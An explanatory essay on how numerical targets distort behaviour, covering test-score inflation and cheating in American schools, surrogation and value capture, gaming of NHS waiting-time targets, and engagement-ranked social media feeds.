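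A school judged by the share of pupils who pass gains nothing by improving a weak pupil who still fails, or a strong one who would have passed anyway. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach tested whether schools respond to this incentive. They used records from Chicago, which introduced its own accountability rules in 1996 and came under the similar No Child Left Behind Act in 2002. For each reform, they compared pupils tested under the new rules with earlier pupils who started from similar scores. Pupils in the middle of the range did noticeably better under the new rules in both reading and mathematics. The weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The pass mark differed between grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers gave more attention to pupils near whichever mark applied.

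That is diverted effort of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, except that teachers shifted their attention between children instead of between tasks. The average score rose without anyone having to cheat. But the gains were on the tests that carried the consequences, so even the pupils in the middle may have learned less than their scores implied.

The education researcher Daniel Koretz had found reason for that doubt a decade earlier. His 1991 paper, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, reported on third-grade pupils, aged about eight or nine, in a large and poor urban district. The district used one commercial test, Test C, until the spring of 1986, then switched to another, Test B. Average mathematics scores dropped by roughly half a school year when the new test arrived and recovered over the next four years. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36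 schools. These pupils scored about half a school year lower than pupils had in 1986, when teachers were still preparing classes for that test. The recovery on Test B therefore seems to have come largely from familiarity with Test B.

Researchers call this score inflation, which means that scores rise more on a test with consequences than on tests without them. It supports Campbell's warning about test scores. The pressure in this district was mild by later standards, because no formal penalty depended on scores, though teachers felt strongly that they had to raise them.

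Critics dispute how much the study can prove. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, calls the evidence for score inflation "less than abundant" and complains that the district and its tests are anonymous, so no one can check them. Nonpartisan Education Review, a site that publishes such criticism, adds that later studies of this kind did not control for differences in what the tests cover or how schools administer them. This second objection is weaker against Koretz's comparison of Test C results in 1986 and 1990 than against comparisons between different tests, because a test's content cannot explain a fall in scores on that same test. A change in the district's population is also unlikely to be the cause, because minority enrolment in the sample's typical school changed by less than 2 percentage points over those years.

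Later studies also found score inflation on publicly named tests. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Brian Jacob compared state test results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils without consequences for their schools. He found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* made the same comparison for Texas, where scores on the state test had risen much faster than NAEP scores. Differences in content could explain part of such a gap, but if pupils are learning more mathematics, some of that learning should normally show up on another mathematics test.

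Some staff went further and altered the answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for this in Chicago's records of the Iowa Test, a multiple-choice exam, for pupils in the third to seventh grades. They looked for classes whose scores jumped unusually far but fell back once the pupils moved on to another teacher. They also looked for suspicious answer patterns, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or missing easy questions but getting hard ones right. Neither sign is proof alone, since a good teacher can cause a jump and pupils can share a misconception. Together, the two signs indicated serious cheating by teachers or administrators in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year.

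The district later retested a group of classrooms under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms the method had flagged, while classes whose gains had looked genuine largely kept them. Jacob and Levitt also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They single out rules with a sharp cut-off, where a few more correct answers can decide whether a school faces a penalty. Most classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating, so answer-changing cannot explain most of the inflation that others found. Ordinary test preparation is the more likely cause.

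Accountability has also raised achievement on tests that nobody had a reason to prepare for. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared NAEP trends in states where the federal law introduced penalties for schools with low scores with trends in states that already had such penalties before 2002, where the law changed less. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations. It also raised eighth-grade mathematics scores, particularly among low-achieving groups, but not reading scores in either grade. Jennings and Lauen (2016), quoted by the Nonpartisan Education Review, likewise accept that the law's average effects extended beyond the state tests.

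Higher scores on a second test could still fade before they helped pupils, so David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues followed Texas high-school pupils from the 1990s into adulthood in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment and Earnings* (2016). Texas rated its schools partly by pass rates on the state test, and the rate needed for each rating changed over time, so the researchers could compare year groups at the same school that had faced different amounts of pressure. When a school was at risk of the lowest rating, its pupils did better on the test. Years later they were more likely to have attended college and finished a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25.

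In the same study, however, schools close to earning a rating above "acceptable" showed no overall benefit from the pressure, and their low-scoring pupils later had markedly less education and lower earnings. Many of these schools seem to have responded by classifying weak pupils as having special educational needs, which exempted them from the count. A school near the higher rating could reach it by reclassifying a few pupils, whereas a school near the bottom had too many failing pupils to reclassify them all and so had to teach them.

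Pressure therefore did good where teaching was the practical way to raise the score and the scores that counted were those of the pupils who most needed help, but did harm where the school had an easier way to raise it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, k was small or negative for the struggling schools, because more work on the tested mathematics seems to have helped pupils with later courses too. RAND had found that Texas's state test exaggerated pupils' progress, but some of the learning there was real and lasted.

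How strongly a measure influences people also depends on details that officials can change. C-SAIL, an American research centre on school standards, recommends replacing the single pass mark with an index that has as many levels of performance as possible, and giving more weight to pupils' progress than to the level they have reached. A school would then earn credit for a weak pupil who improves but stays below the old pass mark, which removes much of the reason to concentrate on pupils near that mark. The change would not stop teachers from drilling pupils in the format of the test, because drilling also raises progress scores.

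### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows that the unmeasured task matters but neglects it to earn the bonus. If the employer removed the bonus, the worker would divide their time sensibly again. In surrogation, by contrast, the person has come to treat the measure as the goal, so removing the bonus may not be enough to change their behavior.

In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure of a strategy as though it were the strategy itself, and tested it in two experiments. Firms often translate a strategy into numbers, so that "keep customers happy" becomes a score on a satisfaction survey. Participants made managerial decisions and were paid either on a single measure of the strategy or on several. Those paid on one measure were more likely to surrogate than those paid on several,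 even when the choice that maximised the measure worked against the strategy.

Someone who maximises a measure for pay may only want the money, so the experiments changed the incentives. Participants still favoured the measure after they were no longer paid for it, and even when favouring it cost them money. Greed is unlikely to explain this, though habit might explain some of it.

Choi and colleagues explain the effect by attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager asked whether customers are loyal may instead report their survey scores. This happens only when the easier answer is readily available and the person does not consciously reject it. A second measure probably helps because one can rise while the other falls, which forces the manager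 to consider what each was meant to measure.

Most follow-up studies have changed the design, so they extend the finding more than they replicate it. The same three researchers reported in 2013 that managers who had helped select a strategy were less prone to surrogation, but only taking part in the discussion beforehand did not seem to have the same effect. Later work by Paul Black, Tayler and others found that pay is not necessary for surrogation. Giving managers a measure was enough to produce some, even when they knew it counted no more than other measures towards their pay.

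Jeremiah Bentley (2019) proposed that people can act on a measure first and come to believe in it afterwards. In his experiment, tying pay to one measure led people to make distorted decisions, and they then believed more strongly that the measure drove the outcome. Changing their beliefs may have spared them the discomfort of acting against them. Two of his results support this explanation. The effect was larger among people who valued consistency highly, and letting people explain their decisions in words reduced both the distortion and the surrogation. If Bentley is right, diverting effort from a task can itself cause surrogation, because people who neglect the task for long enough find reasons to think it was never important.

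Surrogation is much harder to recognise outside an experiment. Tayler and Michael Harris argue that it contributed to the scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo, where employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships, which it measured by cross-selling, the number of products each customer held. Managers may have come to think that more products meant a better relationship. But employees under pressure to meet sales quotas had a reason to open false accounts even if they did not believe this, and what they did is consistent with either explanation.

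Some executives want surrogation. Jeff Reinking and colleagues studied 27 managers, from middle ranks to executives, and found that senior people deliberately designed dashboards so that operational managers would treat the measures as the strategy. Those operational managers reported that measures tailored to their work improved their own results and the company's, though their reports are not an independent test of performance. Still, a warehouse supervisor who pursues a well-chosen figure for late deliveries may serve the strategy better than one who tries to interpret the strategy anew each day. The risk is that the figure stops serving the strategy and nobody notices.

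### Taking on an institution's values

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that the same substitution happens to people's values, in private life as well as at work. He calls this value capture, and *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) defines it by three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. They enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate their practical reasoning. Nguyen has since written a book on the subject for general readers, *The Score*, and Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the simplified version takes over".

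Nguyen's opening example is a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends. The relative had looked forward to operas and long dinners, but the friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused the opera because it involved too little walking and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily totals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than friendship. The step count was clearer than anything else they had to weigh, and no device measured the value of a dinner.

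Nguyen accepts some uses of numbers. Someone may adopt a daily step count as a rough guide to health, then stop after a few months to ask whether they feel better, and keep, change or drop the count accordingly. That person still judges the count by the richer value, health. Value capture can also occur without changing a person's stated beliefs. An academic may sincerely say she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by how often others cite it and choose her next topic on that basis. Nguyen calls this application capture, and it is close to the surrogation that Choi and colleagues describe.

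His main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants had to find out what each one was for. Some trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities nearby, so choosing between them made applicants think about the career they wanted. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder studied assumed they should attend the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Schools that kept to a mission outside the ranking formula fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants, and most eventually gave up that mission.

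Nguyen separates these two effects. The schools faced penalties, so they may have diverted effort while their administrators' own values stayed the same. He thinks most of the students had been captured, but that is less certain than the conclusion about the schools, because employers look at rankings and an applicant who wants a good job has a practical reason to care about them. Applicants who discuss law schools online may also be unusually interested in rank. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations publishes to compare quality of life across countries, is a better example of capture. Its creators warned at length that it was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments largely ignored the warnings and became intensely concerned with their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

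People often choose value capture, but Nguyen argues that it is still bad because values need to fit the people who hold them. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he says that people try out a specific goal, notice whether life under it is absorbing or dreary, and adjust the goal. Institutions need numbers that many offices can record in the same way and add together, so their measures leave out whatever varies from one person to another. Someone who adopts such a measure unchanged gives up the adjustment and is likely to end up with a goal that fits badly. Nguyen does not think values ought to come from inside a person, since everyone learns them from parents, friends and teachers, and he is undecided about whether value capture violates autonomy.

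He gives his own rock climbing as an example. Climbers grade routes by difficulty, and most beginners try to work their way up the grades. Doing so made him miserable. He started looking for elegant routes instead and climbing them with as much control as he could, and he came home from climbing trips restored.

The game designer Jane McGonigal views such scores more favourably. In *Reality Is Broken* she argues that points and levels are a force for good because they can make monotonous tasks fun. Many people who want to learn a language or exercise more fail because the daily work is dull, and they buy a step counter or use a language app with points because they expect the score to motivate them. On this view, the score helps people do what they had already decided to do. Nguyen grants much of this, and accepts that step counters do seem to get people walking, that value capture is not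 always wrong, and that some climbers flourish by pursuing the grades that made him unhappy.

He replies that agreeing to adopt a measure does not make it suit the person who adopts it. He compares it to clicking "accept" on a software licence, where the user consents to all the terms but has no say in them. This fairly describes what the holidaymakers gave up, but the loss matters less for someone who would otherwise not have exercised, since that person had no carefully adjusted routine to lose. McGonigal's defence is also strongest for scores that people choose and can abandon. Nguyen could stop caring about climbing grades as soon as they made him unhappy, whereas a law school that stopped caring about its rank lost students and money.

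## Gaming around a threshold: waiting-time targets in English hospitals

Hospital managers in England were even less free than American law schools to ignore a score. In 2001 the government began publishing an annual rating of up to three stars for each hospital in the National Health Service (NHS), the country's tax-funded health system. Managers of badly rated hospitals risked dismissal, and some of the most important targets limited how long patients could wait. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet industry, where managers worked to production targets for about 60 years. Economists had documented how those managers met their targets without producing what the planners wanted.

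### What a target regime assumes

A central authority that governs by targets sets numerical goals for organisations, measures each one against them, and rewards or penalises managers accordingly. Bevan and Hood identify two assumptions behind this. The first is that the measured part of the work can stand for the whole. They borrow a distinction between dials, which give readings that people can act on directly, and tin openers, which only show that there is something to investigate. A hospital's raw death rate is a tin opener, because it may be high either because care was poor or because patients were very ill when they arrived. Medicine has few dials, many tin openers and large areas with no usable data. A government that rewards only the dials encourages hospitals to neglect everything else, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a job with several tasks. If it rewards the tin openers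 as well, it will penalise some good hospitals and miss some bad ones.

The second assumption is that few managers will game the figures. Some organisations report their own failures. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplants in 2000 and suspended the operations itself. Others don't volunteer bad news but don't hide it either. Bevan and Hood worry about those who share the government's aims but will manipulate the figures when they have a reason and an opportunity. Targets can lead honest managers to do the same, because they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

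When a hospital reports that it has met a target, ministers can't tell from the figure whether all is well. Other work may have suffered, staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or someone may have altered the data.

Soviet managers gamed their targets in three main ways. One was to avoid exceeding the plan by much, because planners usually based next year's target on this year's output. The economist Alec Nove wrote that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". This is called the ratchet effect, and Bevan and Hood cite evidence of it in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

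A threshold effect arises when every producer has to reach the same standard. Producers below the standard have a reason to improve, but those above it gain nothing from extra effort and may let their performance slip, so results crowd around the target. Crowding and the ratchet effect are hard to prevent together, because targets based on each producer's own past results reduce crowding but strengthen the ratchet effect, while a common standard does the reverse.

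Output distortion means meeting the target at the expense of work that the target doesn't measure. The Soviet factories that made only very large or very small nails are an example. Critics complained from Stalin's time to Gorbachev's about the neglect of quality.

### Shorter waits under the star ratings

By the middle of the decade the star ratings covered about 600 NHS trusts, organisations that each run one or more hospitals or another service such as ambulances. Officials condensed about 50 kinds of indicator, including a small set of key targets, into one grade for each trust. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also assessed their hospitals, but they did not publish ratings to shame the weakest or tie direct rewards and penalties to the results. Comparing them with England gives some idea of what the ratings achieved.

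Accident and emergency (A&E) departments had to discharge, admit or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients stayed longer. Between April and June 2004, 5.3 per cent did, even though more people were using the departments. Public auditors found evidence that the shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

Long waits for planned hospital treatment almost vanished too. At the end of March 2003, according to official figures, virtually nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year. The share was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, where waits had generally not improved. The ratings may not explain all of the difference, because England may have differed in other ways, such as how much extra it spent on waiting lists.

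The ambulance figures help separate the effect of a target from the effect of its penalties. Since 1996, ambulance trusts had been told to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only 40 per cent. The target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reported nearly 70 per cent.

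### Altered times and uncounted patients

These improvements were large, but trusts supplied much of the data the government used to judge them. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health regulator, examined the distribution of ambulance response times. If times are recorded accurately, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. The inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" times to bring them below eight minutes. Some records had a tall spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes.

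The definition of a life-threatening call was also unclear, and the share of emergency calls that trusts put in that category ranged from under 10 to over 50 per cent. Critics alleged that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, which would help them reach the 75 per cent target but make rural patients wait longer.

Doctors reported in surveys that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the building until they were confident they could deal with them within four hours, and those ambulances could not answer other calls. Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to get an emergency admission into a bed, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

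Patients' accounts also disagreed with the official record. In 2004–05 hospitals reported dealing with 96 per cent of A&E patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said their visit had been that short. Memories are unreliable and survey respondents may not be typical, so the 19-point gap does not measure the amount of falsification. The survey also suggests that some of the improvement was real, because only 69 per cent had reported such a short visit two years earlier.

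The most serious harm Bevan and Hood describe fell on patients whom the target did not count. To see new eye patients within the required time, a major hospital cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments for existing patients. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, according to a parliamentary committee, and the true number is probably higher. The new patients did get their appointments sooner, so even an accurate record of their waits would not have revealed the problem.

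A single grade for a whole trust could hide such failures. A trust with three stars might have a dangerously poor clinical service, and a trust with no stars might have an excellent one. When Rowan and colleagues compared the ratings with the clinical quality of adult intensive care in 2004, they found no relationship.

It is hard to know how common gaming was. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 trusts found that three of them, about 7 per cent, had deliberately misreported their waiting lists. This was far lower than the proportion of ambulance trusts with altered times, which was a third. Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of trusts gamed their targets, but they could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the data systematically and most of the evidence had come to light by chance.

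### Shorter stays and fewer deaths

Kelman and Friedman (2007), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, judged the four-hour target much more favourably. They used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England to look for neglect of unmeasured work and for gaming. They define gaming more narrowly than Bevan and Hood do, as making measured performance look better than it is. Waits fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and Kelman and Friedman found no evidence of any of the harmful effects critics had predicted.

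Propper and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used policy differences between the countries of the United Kingdom as a natural experiment. They also found that the targets shortened waits, and they found no evidence that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored care.

These findings conflict less with Bevan and Hood's than they first appear to. An average across all hospitals may show no damage even if a minority behaved badly. And the altered ambulance times and cancelled eye appointments arose under targets other than the four-hour one.

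Neither shorter waits nor the absence of gaming proves that patients were healthier. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examined whether they were, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 A&E departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The target was then for 95 per cent of patients to wait no more than four hours. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what it earned from an average visit.

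They had no records from before the target, and every English hospital faced it, so they could not compare hospitals with and without it. Instead they used the large spike in departures just before the four-hour mark. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who left before three hours or after six hours and 40 minutes, then used it to estimate when the patients in between would have left without the target. By this estimate, the target shortened stays in that range by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for the patients who left within four hours only because of the target.

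The same method can be used to study deaths, but patients who need longer stays tend to be sicker, so moving some of their departures forward changes the death rate of those who leave before four hours. An invented example shows how Gruber and colleagues allow for this. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients who leave in the last hour before the limit would have left then anyway, and the target brought the other 20 forward. If the normal death rate is 2 per cent for the 80 and 4 per cent for the 20, the expected rate for all 100 is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 per cent. If only 2.1 per cent die, the target has lowered the rate by 0.3 percentage points.

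In the real data, the share of patients who died within 30 days was about 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a reduction of 14 per cent. After a year, the reduction had shrunk to about 3 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the patients doctors hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours. If doctors had picked the healthiest, few of them would have died even if they had waited longer. Gruber and colleagues tested the assumption by applying the same method to patients' ages, which the target cannot change, and found no significant effect, as expected if the assumption holds. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, however, which would make the estimated benefit too small.

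They also checked whether staff had falsified the times. Genuine times should end in each of the ten digits about equally often, whereas invented times tend to favour some digits. By this test, staff had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records. A spike just below a limit can therefore reflect real changes in timing as well as false records. A doctor watching the clock can decide about a patient a few minutes sooner, but an ambulance crew already on the road has less scope to save time.

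The target distorted medical decisions. It raised the share of patients admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12 per cent. Gruber and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of procedures or days in hospital, so doctors seem to have admitted many of these patients only to end their recorded wait. The Institute for Fiscal Studies puts the extra cost at £95 per affected patient, an increase of about 5 per cent.

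The extra admissions do not seem to explain the lives saved. Waiting times and deaths fell more for patients with more serious conditions, but their admissions did not rise more. When the wards were crowded, doctors made fewer extra admissions, yet deaths fell by about as much. This suggests that faster treatment saved the lives, although neither comparison is a controlled experiment.

Gruber and colleagues measured what the four-hour limit added once hospitals had the staff and computer systems to track it, not the effect of the whole policy since its introduction. They also assumed that the limit did not affect patients who left within three hours. They found support for this assumption, but also found that new arrivals likely to need a longer stay waited longer when many other patients were close to the limit.

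The four-hour target probably did more good than harm in the years these studies cover. Long waits are dangerous in themselves, so most practical ways of shortening them helped patients, just as struggling schools in Texas helped their pupils when teaching was the practical way to raise scores. This judgment is limited to emergency care and does not count patients who lost out elsewhere, such as those who missed their eye appointments. It also does not apply to the ambulance target, where staff could improve the figures by altering the records.

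### Long waits and league tables in 2026

The NHS has not met the 95 per cent standard over a full year since 2013–14. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), the NHS dealt with 74.9 per cent of visits within four hours in 2025–26, up from a low of 70.8 per cent three years earlier. That average combines about 97 per cent at urgent treatment centres and other units for minor injuries with 60.9 per cent at major departments, which take the most serious cases.

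The average can therefore rise without any improvement in major departments if more people with minor injuries visit the faster units. Those units handled about 32 per cent of visits in 2011–12 and 37 per cent in 2025–26. If the mix of visits had not changed, the latest performance in each type of department would give a national figure of about 73.4 per cent, 1.5 percentage points lower than the actual figure. This shift is not necessarily gaming, because the NHS wants people with minor injuries to use those units.

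From 2023 the NHS set lower interim targets, most of which applied only to March. The target for March 2026 was 78 per cent, and the result was 77.1 per cent. The National Audit Office points out that such targets do not reflect the seasonal pattern of A&E waits, which are usually worst in winter. They also give hospitals an incentive to concentrate their efforts in one month, as some did in the early 2000s when they knew when they would be measured.

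The share of patients who stay in A&E for 12 hours or longer has risen from about 3 per cent before the pandemic to about 10 per cent. The Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026) reports that the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving are about twice as high after a 12-hour stay as after a two-hour stay, after allowing for differences in patients' health and background. But the four-hour target counts a stay of five hours and a stay of 15 equally as failures, so a hospital cannot improve its percentage by hurrying a patient who has already stayed more than four hours.

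The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the professional body for emergency doctors, argues that the target steers hospitals towards the patients who are least ill. Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick* examined this claim at Homerton, a hospital in east London. In 2025–26 Homerton dealt with 81.7 per cent of A&E patients within four hours, above the interim standard, but 972 patients waited more than 12 hours for a bed.

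The hospital's board mainly blamed a shortage of free beds, along with rising demand and more complex cases. About one in six beds held a patient who was well enough to leave but waiting for a care home place or other support. A hospital in that position can treat a sprained ankle and send the patient home, but it has no bed for someone with pneumonia.

National figures support this explanation. Annual emergency admissions from A&E grew from 3.7 million in 2011–12 to 4.8 million in 2025–26, while the number of general hospital beds fell slightly, from about 106,000 to 103,000. Average occupancy rose from 87 to 92 per cent. In April 2026, patients well enough to go home accounted for 14.7 per cent of all days spent in hospital beds. NHS England, which runs the service, estimates from past patterns that 115,000 to 120,000 beds might bring four-hour performance back to 95 per cent.

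Full beds also explain better than the target why waits grew when they did. The four-hour limit was already in place when hospitals were meeting it, so the limit alone cannot explain the increase. It may still influence who waits when beds run out, because a manager short of staff can protect the hospital's four-hour percentage by assigning them to patients who will leave quickly. Homerton's figures are consistent with either explanation. In 2025 NHS England set its first numerical limit for very long stays, that no more than 10 per cent of visits should last 12 hours or longer. This gives hospitals some reason to hurry even for patients who have already waited more than four hours.

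The government also returned to public rankings in September 2025. The league tables rank 205 trusts on about 30 indicators, including waiting times, access to cancer care and finances, according to the trade magazine HSJ (2026). Thea Stein, chief executive of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, wants the government to scrap them. She accepts the underlying system as a tool for managers but argues that the rankings obscure the quality of local services and create the conditions for gaming.

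The Princess Alexandra Hospital trust ranked 94th on the A&E standard in the first quarter, 55th in the second and 13th of 123 in the third. Two directors of NHS England praised its progress in a report to their board. In a paper later reported by HSJ, a local health partnership attributed the rise between July and September mainly to a change in how the trust recorded same-day emergency care, in which patients are treated without staying overnight. Two sets of the trust's data were also inconsistent, and the partnership warned that the improvement "may not be real".

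A change in recording could raise a hospital's score without any patient being treated faster. If a hospital deals with 60 of 100 patients within four hours, its score is 60 per cent. If it then starts counting another 20 patients, all of whom leave within four hours, its score rises to 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent.

None of this shows that the trust meant to mislead anyone, and hospitals can have good reasons to change how they record patients. The paper's explanation also accounts for the rise from 94th to 55th more clearly than for the later rise to 13th. But NHS officials had praised the result as an example of what local teams could achieve, and similar doubts had arisen before. The Nuffield Trust notes that in January 2018 a regulator announced a formal review of A&E reporting, partly because it was unclear how trusts recorded newer forms of same-day care.

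### Making targets harder to game

Bevan and Hood did not want to abolish targets, because alternatives such as direct orders from the centre had well-known problems too. When NHS England later planned to abandon the four-hour target, Black (2022) answered critics who called it arbitrary by pointing out that much longer waits cause more deaths among admitted patients. The Health Foundation's *On targets* recommends reviewing targets regularly, relying less on penalties and doing more to help hospitals improve. Weaker penalties would reduce the temptation to game a target, but they might also reduce the effort to meet it. The ambulance target existed for six years before it counted towards star ratings, and during that time some trusts remained far below it.

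Bevan and Hood would instead make the assessment less predictable. The government would publish its procedures in advance and the full details afterwards, but hospitals would not know exactly what it would measure or when. They compare this with speed cameras, since drivers may know where the cameras are but not which are switched on or what speed triggers them. Like Manheim's proposal to keep the exact measure secret, this sacrifices some openness.

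Bevan and Hood illustrate the need for uncertainty with Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths at doctors' practices, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. They argue that if he had known the threshold for an alert, he would probably have stayed below it.

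They also call for an independent body to audit the data behind performance ratings. Ministers who want to announce success have little reason to question good figures. In the Soviet Union, officials who supervised factories depended on the same indicators as the managers, and they sometimes encouraged the gaming. An independent audit could help settle disputes like the one over Princess Alexandra before anyone presents the hospital as a model.

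An audit of waiting times would not have protected the eye patients, because the target did not cover their appointments. Bevan and Hood recommend unannounced visits for such cases, so that inspectors can talk to staff and patients. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s, staff were distressed by the very high death rates among children after heart surgery, and a visit might have uncovered the problem where statistics alone did not. Bevan and Hood add that inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia rarely finish a visit without a useful tip from staff.

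## Clicks and approval as targets for recommender systems and chatbots

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user of a site sees, can drift away from what users want without anyone intending it, whereas an ambulance crew has to alter a record to improve its response time without driving faster. Developers train a recommender system to predict how users will respond to each item. The system shows the items with the highest predictions, and users' responses become training data for the next version. Chatbot developers run a similar loop when they train a model on users' ratings of its answers.

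### How a feed learns from clicks

Users of Twitter, now X, publish about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to the review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Social media platforms depend on advertising, so they want to keep people entertained, but that goal is too broad for a program to use in choosing the next post. Most large platforms therefore rank posts mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching.

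The program first removes illegal material and picks a set of candidate posts. For each candidate, it predicts the probability that the user will take each kind of action, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds the results. The post with the highest total goes to the top. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

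Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it, but a 2 per cent chance of liking a political insult and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. With a reply weighted 27 times as heavily as a like, the photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154 and the insult scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29. The insult appears first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

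Choosing the posts with the highest predictions also favours posts the program overrated, just as hiring by test score favours candidates who got lucky on the test. New data corrects some of these errors, because users ignore overrated posts. But it can't correct for the difference between replying to a post and being glad to have seen it. If a user replies angrily to an insult, the prediction was right, which can lead the program to show more insults. People also adapt to the ranking, with users following accounts that keep appearing in their feeds and authors learning to write what it favours.

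In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and added the time people spent watching. Google explained that longer viewing "signals to us that they're happier with the content" (quoted in Thomas and Uminsky, 2020, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*). Clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long run. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, objected that the new measure favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who believed that other media were lying to them watched more YouTube.

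Thomas and Uminsky also repeat the charge that YouTube's recommendations drew viewers into extremism. Later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were already looking for them. To measure a recommendation algorithm's effect, researchers have to separate it from the effect of users' existing preferences.

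### What people click and what they say they want

Economists usually trust revealed preferences, which people show by what they do, over stated preferences, which they report when asked. People lose nothing by answering a survey inaccurately, and they may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. But the two kinds of preference can differ even when people answer honestly, because a click is quick and often a reflex, while a survey question makes people stop and think.

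Users' clicks are real choices, but they also depend on which options the system offers. Thomas and Uminsky quote Zeynep Tufekci, a critic of recommender systems, who compares them to a school cafeteria that has noticed children's taste for sugar, salt and fat and automatically loads the next plate with more.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in one random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether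 they wanted to see tweets like it.

Tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, a tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63 per cent of the time. Among political tweets alone, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

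Participants said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. That extra time did not mean that users wanted the feed's political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted. The new top ten were happier, less angry and less partisan. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and attacks on those opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, much of that hostility disappeared and readers did not see more from their own side. This is a weak test of what a platform could do with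 all its tweets, because the re-ranking had only about 20 to choose from and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them.

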